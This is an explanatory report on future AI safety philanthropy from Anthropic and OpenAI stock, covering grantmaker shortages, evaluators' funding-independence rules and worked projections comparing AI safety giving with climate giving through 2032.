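Coefficient Giving says it doesn't have enough people to choose grants. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) wrote that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, that money usually goes unspent for another year.

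At those rates, granting $10 billion a year would take between 100 and 330 grantmakers, and the field has perhaps 30 to 60. That gap is much easier to fill than the shortage of researchers, but Coefficient is struggling to fill it. It extended its May application deadline because too few people had applied. Muehlhauser said recent graduates can do well in generalist roles, but Coefficient can hire only so many before it needs more experienced managers.

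The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wasn't convinced. He named five organisations that he thought could each put another $10 million to good use, including METR, which tests advanced AI systems, and MATS, which trains researchers. The fund's temporary evaluators direct millions of dollars after a month or two of work, so he asked why Coefficient couldn't do the same.

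Muehlhauser answered that a good group can still lack money for several reasons. Coefficient may not have had time to look at it again, or the group may want other funders. It might also do some good with more money, but less per dollar than Coefficient requires.

A shortage of grantmakers explains only the lack of time. Another donor with a lower standard could immediately fund the projects that fall below Coefficient's, so the field could take more money than Coefficient's experience suggests, though each extra dollar would do less.

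Coefficient also wants organisations that don't exist yet, such as more specialist auditors and a credible scorecard for AI companies. It has shifted staff towards finding founders for these, which takes far more work per dollar than answering applications, and closed one request for proposals to free up staff time. Its recruitment post *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* advertised for headhunters, and Coefficient expected to have trouble finding enough qualified ones too.

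Elizabeth Barnes wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR's main constraint was hiring excellent researchers and engineers. She added that fundraising limited recruitment to some degree because AI companies' pay had risen so steeply, so more money would relieve part of METR's staff shortage.

### Spending that needs few people

Some uses of money need hardly any new staff. *Ideas for how to spend very large amounts of money*, a post from November 2025, gives rough limits on how much could be spent on several of them.

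| Use | Rough limit |
|---|---|
| Hiring 250 people away from AI companies | $7bn a year |
| Raising public awareness | $500m a year |
| Computing power for human researchers | $100m a year |
| Masks for everyone in the United States | $3bn, once |
| US residence for 100 foreign researchers | $100m, once |

The largest item is pay for 250 people, assumed to be $100 million a year each for 50 exceptional people and $10 million each for the other 200. This would cost more than foundations give to climate, so donors could in principle close the gap by funding this item alone, but it would be a poor use of the money. The post notes that the best employees are already rich and often loyal to their companies, and that people who enjoy making AI more capable may not be good at safety research.

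The awareness figure is also optimistic. According to the post, the most expensive American public awareness campaign that was easy to find, an anti-smoking campaign, cost about $80 million a year. The masks are a biosecurity measure, which falls outside the narrow definition of AI safety.

Computing power is the most promising way to spend billions, because AI systems can now do some of the research. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, by a member of Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, sets out how a funder might do it in stages:

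1. A team gets $5 million to build an automated research process, such as one that searches a model for signs of dangerous goals. It agrees with the funder in advance on a measure of success.
2. If results improve as the team spends more, it gets $14 million to see whether the improvement continues.
3. If it does, the funder adds $108 million, of which $100 million pays for running the process.

Only $14 million of the $127 million total goes on staff and other overheads. About 80 projects of this size would use up $10 billion. The author wants funders to spend $1 billion to $50 billion a year across the field for the next two to three years.

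The weak point is the measure of success, because a team that gets $100 million for finding more problems has a reason to look for ones that are easy to count. The author accepts this risk and would stop a project if its measure no longer tracked safety, but the funder would again need expert grantmakers to tell when that had happened. The author's employer, Apollo Research, also has an interest. It became a public benefit corporation in January 2026 and sells tools for monitoring AI agents, and companies like it could receive these grants.

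The LessWrong post on Anthropic's ownership tentatively proposes spending most AI safety money on computing power during a period of very rapid AI progress, and suggests this could absorb tens of billions of dollars. But it also raises doubts about whether donors will be able to buy enough computing power at that point, or use it well.

Donors could also fund prizes, security engineering, large institutes and university programmes. Funders need few staff to run a prize, but researchers still have to do the work. Donors could pay AI companies to protect their data centres better, though this would subsidise some of the world's richest firms. Institutes and universities can hire computer scientists and engineers from other jobs, which is quicker than training new ones.

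Funders' current plans are much smaller than any of this. In March, UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026) told the university's science faculty that Coefficient wanted projects to bring new people into the field. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* seeks research on the risks of many AI agents interacting. In 2025, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced the Alignment Project, a pooled fund that has £27 million and has chosen its first 60 grantees. Distributing $10 billion would take well over 200 funds of that size. The OpenAI Foundation could work on a larger scale if it pays for the independent evaluators and public checks that Zaremba wants, but he hasn't said how much either would cost.

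### Which groups will take it

Many safety groups test or criticise the companies whose stock would fund them, so gifts from donors who hold Anthropic stock raise the same doubts about independence as the OpenAI Foundation's grants.

METR has the strictest funding rule of the large evaluators. It has never taken funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The rule used to be looser. Barnes wrote that METR was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. In March 2026, METR told Transformer that it refused money from AI companies' executives and from people it worked with directly on major risk decisions, but was usually stricter in practice.

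The current rule still lets METR accept free access to companies' models, and METR uses a significant amount of it. METR also takes money from Longview's pooled funds and accepts grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, holds most of his wealth in Anthropic stock. The rule doesn't cover Tallinn because he is an investor rather than an employee.

Epoch AI's *Funders* describes a different approach, which includes paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. When choosing partners, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes, and it aims to charge at least what industry consultants do. It names its larger donors and clients. It also invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor stocks, so it gains financially when the industry does well. These ties are less troubling than they would be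 for an auditor, because Epoch doesn't recommend policies.

| Group | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None, but accepts free use of models | Refuses |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses | Refuses at present |
| Apollo Research | Market-rate fees only, from companies it tests | No published rule |
| FAR.AI | Up to 10% of its revenue | No published rule in March 2026 |
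| Epoch AI | Accepts fees | No published ban |

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that companies should pay evaluators fairly, as companies in older industries do. Apollo won't accept a fee that depends on its findings, and it removes staff from evaluations of companies in which they have a financial interest. These rules resemble those for financial auditors, who are also paid by the firms they check.

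FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, counts money from charities acting on behalf of AI companies toward its 10% limit on revenue from those companies, according to its *We are committed to transparency*. The limit would probably cover Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, so if FAR.AI had revenue of $20 million, it could take no more than $2 million from the fund and all AI companies combined. The Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had no published policy on employees' gifts when Transformer checked. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists about $120,000 of access to OpenAI's products as a donation.

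Strict rules about whose money a group accepts will probably change who funds each group more than how much the field receives. If Anthropic's staff pay for alignment research that Coefficient would otherwise have funded, Coefficient can spend more on METR. This works as long as groups with strict rules can get enough money from other sources. METR already has other funders, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and individuals at the trading firm Jane Street. Finding enough money would be harder if every evaluator adopted METR's rule and grew tenfold.

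### Groups that want to stop or slow AI

Critics also fear that the new donors will not fund anyone who threatens the industry. Transformer wrote that MIRI, PauseAI and Evitable were unlikely to receive much from sales of Anthropic stock. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". One commenter on the LessWrong post expected most donations from Anthropic's shareholders to go to "inoffensive safety research".

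Anthropic has written that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and that it would probably do so if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Another commenter inferred from this that Anthropic's leaders would welcome a modest slowdown. But a donor could support a pause that everyone joins and still refuse to fund campaigners who want Anthropic to stop now.

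The fear is reasonable for employees, whose jobs and remaining shares depend on the company. It applies less to large investors. Tallinn, for example, supports MIRI and wants speed limits on AI. PauseAI and MIRI had only about 25 of the 1,100 people in the 2025 count, so total giving would barely fall if donors ignored them. But the field could still shift towards work that AI companies find convenient.

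Pooled funds partly solve this problem, because the donor doesn't pick the recipients. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft, governments and foundations also contributed. No single company could end the fund by withdrawing. But pooling leaves decisions to a few managers, who often share their donors' outlook. Transformer warned that if Anthropic's staff let Coefficient choose recipients for them, Coefficient's blind spots would affect more of the funding.

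A group with twenty funders can risk offending one, so many separate donors would give critics of the AI industry a better chance of getting funded. But each donor needs someone to choose grants, and grantmakers are already scarce, so pooling the money gets it out faster.

### How far the limits cut giving

The table assumes that the field can use $1.3 billion in 2026 and that this capacity grows by either 40% a year, the recent growth rate of its staff, or 60% a year, the recent growth rate of its funding.

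| Year | Capacity at 40% growth | Capacity at 60% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $2.5bn | $3.3bn |
| 2029 | $3.6bn | $5.3bn |
| 2030 | $5.0bn | $8.5bn |
| 2032 | $9.8bn | $21.8bn |

In the middle case, donors would want to give about $4.6 billion a year, including $1.3 billion from existing funders. The field's limited capacity would cut that by 30% to 45% in 2028 and by at most about 20% in 2029. By 2030 the field could use all of it. The actual cuts may be smaller, because many new donors will be slow to start.

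The high case comes to about $16 billion a year. The field could use only about a fifth of that in 2028, and couldn't use all of it until 2032 at the faster growth rate or 2034 at the slower one.

Computing power could shorten both delays. In the middle case, the shortfall in 2028 is $1.3 billion to $2.1 billion, which could fund 12 to 19 automated research projects at $108 million each. No safety group has yet shown that it can use such a grant well, and the first trials would need to start in 2027 for grants this large to be ready by 2028.

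## When AI safety giving could equal climate giving: a worked calculation

At early December share prices, AI safety giving would reach about $5.8 billion a year by 2030 on the middle estimates. That is close to the $6 billion that foundations gave to climate in 2024, but well under half of all climate giving that year. On the high estimates, AI safety giving would pass $15 billion in 2032, which would exceed climate giving only if climate giving had barely grown since 2024.

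### The climate target

Nobody has published a total for climate giving in 2025 yet. Menon and Dooley wrote in June that early indicators suggest it "held firm or continued to increase". Helen Mountford, ClimateWorks' chief executive, said much the same in a conversation published by the Packard Foundation. Both statements rest on surveys and interviews with funders because grant records are still incomplete. ClimateWorks exists to increase climate funding, so it has some incentive to be optimistic.

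For 2026 there are only announcements by individual funders. SEJ's *An Influx of Climate Cash* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, carries a report that many philanthropists are backing away from climate while Michael Bloomberg writes very large cheques. He announced $590 million of new environmental commitments in June. Other funders have kept giving or increased their support:

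- The Climate and Health Funders Coalition awarded more than $225 million in its first year, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Climate and Health Funders Coalition Awards $225 Million in First Year* (2026). Some of this probably pays for health care or adaptation, which ClimateWorks leaves out of its total.
- Forests, People, Climate, a joint effort by foundations to stop tropical deforestation, has raised over $1.2 billion of a planned $2 billion.
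- Giving Green's *Top Climate Nonprofits & Giving Strategies for 2026 and Beyond* (2026) announced $40.5 million of grants.
- Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) put the fund's giving at $40 million in 2025, with at least as much planned for 2026.

Breakthrough Energy, Bill Gates's climate organisation, made the clearest cut when it closed its climate programme in March 2025. Founders Pledge then gave a new group, the Innovation Initiative, $3.5 million as its main funding.

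These announcements can't show whether the total rose. Several cover more than one year, and donors who cut back rarely announce it. Even Bloomberg's $590 million is about 4% of a year's climate giving.

The calculation therefore uses two paths for climate giving, both starting from $15 billion in 2024, the middle of ClimateWorks' range. Giving stays flat on the first path and grows by 20% a year on the second, about as fast as ClimateWorks' estimates rose between 2022 and 2024.

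| Year | All climate giving, flat | All climate giving, 20% growth | Foundations only, flat | Foundations only, 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $15bn | $15bn | $6bn | $6bn |
| 2026 | $15bn | $22bn | $6bn | $9bn |
| 2028 | $15bn | $31bn | $6bn | $12bn |
| 2030 | $15bn | $45bn | $6bn | $18bn |
| 2032 | $15bn | $64bn | $6bn | $26bn |

The truth is probably in between. Foundation giving to climate grew three and a half times between 2019 and 2024, but from a small base. Another eight years of 20% annual growth would need many new donors while some of the old ones are leaving.

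Some of those new donors may have made their money in AI. Eric and Wendy Schmidt and Sergey Brin already fund climate work, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to start this year. Their gifts are likely to be small compared with the total. Climate receives about 2.1% of the world's giving. If AI donors gave away $30 billion a year and the same share went to climate, they would add about $0.6 billion a year.

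### The formula

Existing funders and the limits of the field both have to go into the sum, so the full formula is:

yearly AI safety giving = (pool × payout rate × safety share) + existing giving, up to the most that safety groups can use

Anthropic's charitable stock, valued at the listing price, and Ransohoff's May figure for the OpenAI Foundation total about $470 billion. If donors paid out 10% of that each year, they would grant $47 billion a year. AI safety would need 32% of those grants to reach $15 billion, or 66% to reach the $31 billion that climate would receive in 2028 on the growth path. The table repeats the calculation for slower payouts, leaving out existing giving.

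| Payout rate | Grants to all causes | Share needed for $6bn | Share needed for $15bn | Share needed for $31bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $47bn | 13% | 32% | 66% |
| 5% | $23.5bn | 26% | 64% | Over 100% |
| 1.5% | $7bn | 85% | Over 100% | Over 100% |

If donors give 1.5%, roughly what very rich people have given in the past, the total falls short of $15 billion even if all of it goes to AI safety. It would still be more than climate foundations gave in 2024.

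Existing funders' $1.3 billion only modestly lowers the safety share needed to reach $15 billion, from 32% to 29% at a 10% payout and from 64% to 58% at 5%. The middle estimate of that share is 15% and the high estimate is 31%, so donors would need both a fast payout and a strong preference for AI safety to reach even the flat target.

### Updating the pool

The pool has grown a lot since the listing. Anthropic's stock first fell below its listing price, to a low of $73.85 in the last week of November, then closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). A few days later, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) reported a close of $119.68. The 3 billion charitable shares were worth $221 billion at the low and $359 billion at that close, a difference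 of more than seven times the high estimate of a year's climate giving.

OpenAI's valuation has risen too, though less than the company hoped. In November, Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* that the company had raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. EconoTimes (2026) reports in *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* that OpenAI also cut the planned size of the round from $30 billion to no more than $20 billion, because investors were less interested than it expected, and that it had not finished raising the money by 1 December.

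A full 26% of OpenAI would be worth $325 billion at that valuation. If new investors have diluted the OpenAI Foundation's stake by a tenth, it is worth about $290 billion. This is the least certain number in the pool because it depends on a guess about dilution and on a price that OpenAI has had trouble getting investors to pay.

| Pool | Earlier value | Early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $220bn | $290bn |
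| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $118bn | $162bn |
| Anthropic employees' pledges and match | $70bn | $96bn |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74bn | $101bn |
| Total | $482bn | $649bn |

So the pool is a third larger than the earlier estimate, although no donor has promised anything new.

### Low, middle and high cases

The next table applies the four pools' estimated payout rates and narrow safety shares to the new values. The percentages are averages across the pools.

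| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payout rate | 1.7% | 4.6% | 10.1% |
| Grants to all causes | $11bn | $30bn | $66bn |
| Safety share | 6% | 15% | 31% |
| AI safety grants from AI fortunes | $0.7bn | $4.5bn | $20.2bn |
| Existing giving | $1.3bn | $1.3bn | $1.3bn |
| What donors would want to give to AI safety | $2.0bn | $5.8bn | $21.5bn |

Canelakes cites a total of $617 billion for American giving in 2025. The grants in the middle case equal about 5% of that, and those in the high case about 11%.

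Safety groups couldn't use the middle or high amounts straight away. Suppose the amount they can use grows from $1.3 billion in 2026 by 40% a year in the low case, 50% in the middle and 60% in the high. Actual giving would then look like this:

| Year | Low | Middle | High | Climate, flat | Climate, 20% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | $2.0bn | $2.9bn | $3.3bn | $15bn | $31bn |
| 2029 | $2.0bn | $4.4bn | $5.3bn | $15bn | $37bn |
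| 2030 | $2.0bn | $5.8bn | $8.5bn | $15bn | $45bn |
| 2031 | $2.0bn | $5.8bn | $13.6bn | $15bn | $54bn |
| 2032 | $2.0bn | $5.8bn | $21.5bn | $15bn | $64bn |

The table keeps the pool the same size, so the stock has to rise in value about as fast as donors give it away. That is easy to believe in the low case, where they give away less than 2% a year. In the high case, the stock would have to gain about 10% every year.

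In the middle case, AI safety giving levels off $0.2 billion below the $6 billion that foundations gave to climate in 2024. The inputs are far too rough to distinguish the two amounts, so they are effectively equal. But if foundations' climate giving grows by 20% a year from 2024, it will be three times as large as AI safety giving in 2030.

In the high case, AI safety giving passes $6 billion in 2030, $11.7 billion (the low estimate of all climate giving) in 2031, and $15 billion in 2032. That would require giving to grow almost seventeenfold in six years. If it grew by 40% a year instead, it would pass $15 billion in 2034.

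Even in the high case, AI safety giving exceeds climate giving in 2032 only if climate giving has grown by less than about 4.6% a year since 2024. For AI safety to stay ahead from 2032 through 2036, that growth would have to average less than about 3% a year. If climate giving grows by 20% a year, a match is practically impossible, because climate would receive $64 billion in 2032, nearly as much as the high case provides for all causes together.

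AI safety giving could match climate giving much sooner only if the money went to something that doesn't need many people, such as computing power. In 2028, donors in the high case would want to give $21.5 billion, and safety groups could use $3.3 billion of it in the ordinary way. Reaching $15 billion that year would take another $11.7 billion, enough for about 108 automated research projects at $108 million each. Nobody has yet run one successfully at that price, so 2028 is a theoretical earliest date rather than a likely one.

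**A broader definition.** Under the broad definition of AI safety, the AI fortunes would supply about $9.5 billion a year in the middle case and $37 billion in the high one. Adding the $1.3 billion of existing AI safety giving brings the middle figure to $10.8 billion, still below the low estimate of all climate giving. The true total would be somewhat higher, because the $1.3 billion excludes what other funders already spend on biosecurity and labour research. The field's limits would also restrict giving less, since it could draw on existing economists and public health laboratories. A fair comparison should broaden the definition of climate giving too, but including adaptation would add only about $0.9 billion, by Holder's figure.

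### If share prices halve or double

If Anthropic's share price halved, it would fall to about $60, roughly what investors paid in the company's last private round. If it doubled, it would reach $239, and the company would be worth about $4 trillion. The stock rose 62% from its November low to its early December close, so a doubling may not be far-fetched.

The table shows how much donors would want to give to AI safety if both companies' shares halved or doubled, before accounting for any limit on how much groups can use.

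| Share prices | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halved | $1.6bn | $3.6bn | $11.4bn |
| Early December | $2.0bn | $5.8bn | $21.5bn |
| Doubled | $2.6bn | $10.4bn | $41.6bn |

In the middle case, AI safety giving stays below the low estimate for climate giving even if share prices double. Halving share prices in the high case has a larger effect, because AI safety giving then never reaches $15 billion.

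Doubling the share price in the high case doesn't make AI safety giving match climate giving any sooner. Safety groups could use only $13.6 billion in 2031 whatever the shares were worth, so the extra money would go unspent that year and AI safety giving still wouldn't pass $15 billion until 2032.

The table makes two simplifications with opposite effects. It holds existing giving at $1.3 billion, although Tallinn, the nonprofit of Moskovitz and Tuna, and probably Macroscopic hold Anthropic stock and would have more or less to give as its value changed. It also assumes that donors keep giving the same percentage as they become richer, which very rich Americans didn't do in the early 2020s.

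A higher share price would also let Anthropic's board put more stock into the Public Benefit Fund. The shares reached $123.18 in early December, about 1% below the $124.50 at which the board could reportedly add 2% of the company. At the middle rates for the fund (a 5% payout, with 5% of that going to AI safety), the extra stock would add only about $0.1 billion a year to AI safety giving. What the fund decides to support matters much more to the gap than whether the shares reach $124.50.

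### Which input matters most

Start from the middle case, with $5.8 billion a year, and change one input at a time:

| Input changed | Unfavourable | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Safety shares, low or high | $2.9bn | $10.7bn |
| Payout rates, low or high | $3.2bn | $10.8bn |
| Share prices, halved or doubled | $3.6bn | $10.4bn |

The safety share has a slightly wider range than the other inputs and the least evidence behind it, so new information about donors' choices would improve the forecast more than another estimate of the pool. No single favourable change would raise AI safety giving to $11.7 billion, let alone $15 billion, but any two together would raise it above $20 billion.

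Until about 2030, though, the field's capacity matters more than any of these. Safety groups could use between $2.5 billion and $3.3 billion in 2028, so that year's total would be the same whether donors wanted to give $6 billion or $20 billion. An extra year of building organisations and training people would raise 2028 giving more than another doubling in the value of Anthropic's stock.

The pools differ even more than the inputs do. This table compares how much AI safety would receive from each pool in the middle and high cases.

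| Pool | Middle | High | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' pledges and match | $2.9bn | $8.6bn | $5.7bn |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $1.0bn | $6.5bn | $5.5bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0.4bn | $3.0bn | $2.6bn |
| Public Benefit Fund | $0.3bn | $2.0bn | $1.8bn |

If the employees and co-founders both gave at their high rates and the two institutions gave at their middle rates, donors would want to give AI safety about $17 billion a year. If only the employees gave at their high rate, the total would be $11.6 billion. If only the two institutions did, it would be $10.2 billion. On these estimates, whether AI safety giving matches $15 billion depends on seven founders and a few thousand employees at one company.

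The OpenAI Foundation owns 45% of the pool but supplies only about a tenth of the new AI safety money in the middle case, because of its priorities so far. It could bring AI safety giving to $15 billion by itself by spending a little under 5% of its stake each year, all on AI safety, though nothing it has announced suggests that it will. This assumes that it could sell the shares and that safety groups could use the money.

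Tallinn is the main person missing from these tables. If he gave at Moskovitz's rate, the extra $2.5 billion or more a year would raise the middle case to more than $8 billion, which exceeds what foundations gave to climate in 2024. He has funded the field for years, so he needs less persuading than most of the new donors.

### When a match could happen, and when anyone would know

OpenAI now expects to list in the first half of 2027. If its insiders face a lockup of about 180 days, as most of Anthropic's do, the OpenAI Foundation couldn't sell shares on the stock exchange until the second half of that year. 2028 would still be the first full year in which donors could give freely from every pool.

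| Date | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Mid-May 2027 at the latest | Lockups end for most Anthropic employees |
| Mid-2027 | ClimateWorks publishes its 2025 total, if it keeps to its usual schedule |
| First half of 2027 | OpenAI lists, on its present plan |
| November 2027 at the latest | Lockups end for Anthropic's founders |
| 2028 | First full year in which all four pools could give |
| Mid-2030 | ClimateWorks publishes its 2028 total |
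| 2032 | AI safety giving passes $15 billion in the high case |
| Mid-2034 | ClimateWorks publishes its 2032 total |

ClimateWorks published its 2024 figures on 22 June 2026, almost 18 months after the year ended and about two years after the typical grant was made. Tax filings are available a little sooner. The New York Times obtained the OpenAI Foundation's 2025 filing eleven months after the year ended, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Manifund's list of AI safety funders is much more current, but it mixes grants with commitments and targets.

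The difference in timing will tempt people to announce a match too early. In 2030, for example, somebody could compare that year's AI safety giving with ClimateWorks' total for 2028, the latest available. If climate giving were growing by 20% a year, the 2028 total would be almost a third lower than the 2030 total.

A big deposit could cause the same mistake. Suppose a founder moved $20 billion into a new foundation for AI safety. Newspapers could accurately report that one person had given AI safety more than the world gives to climate in a year, but at a 10% payout, working organisations would get only $2 billion. This kind of gift is likely, because the biggest donors prefer funding intermediaries to giving direct support. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) reports this preference.

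ClimateWorks' estimate of climate giving is also a wide range. If AI safety received $15 billion in a year when that range was the same as for 2024, nobody could say with confidence which field had received more.

### Figures to watch

The first useful figure will be ClimateWorks' total for 2025. A midpoint near $15 billion would support the flat path, and one near $18 billion would support the growth path. In its more reliable count of foundation grants, $6 billion would mean no growth and $7.2 billion would mean 20% growth.

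The table shows how much each pool of AI wealth would have to grant per year, across all causes, to be on course for each case.

| Yearly grants, all causes | Latest known | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $1bn approved in eight months, several hundred million paid | $2.9bn | $8.7bn | $20bn |
| Anthropic co-founders | No total published | $2.4bn | $4.9bn | $16bn |
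| Public Benefit Fund | No timetable | $1.0bn | $5.1bn | $10bn |
| Anthropic employees' accounts | No total published | $4.8bn | $11.5bn | $19bn |

If the OpenAI Foundation's approvals continue at the pace 凤凰网 reported, they will total $1.5 billion a year. That is about 0.5% of its stake, half the rate in the low case, but still a sharp rise for an organisation that began 2025 with about $14 million on hand. The next annual target will show whether the Foundation plans to keep accelerating its giving. If that target stays near $1 billion, even the low case overestimates the Foundation's giving.

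A published breakdown of the Foundation's AI resilience grants would also help. If AI safety in the narrow sense received about 5% of the Foundation's total spending, that would fit the middle case, and 15% would fit the high case.

Employees matter most, but their giving will be harder to follow. In their tax filings, the sponsors of donor-advised funds name the charities they pay but not the donors who recommended the grants. Outsiders will have to rely on indirect signs, such as how much Coefficient and Longview raise from people other than their long-standing backers. If those sums haven't reached several hundred million dollars by the end of 2028, either the employees are giving slowly or they are giving to something else.

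Finally, about 1,100 people worked in AI safety in 2025, and about 3,000 would in 2028 if the field kept growing by 40% a year. Using $15 billion at $500,000 per person would require 30,000 people.
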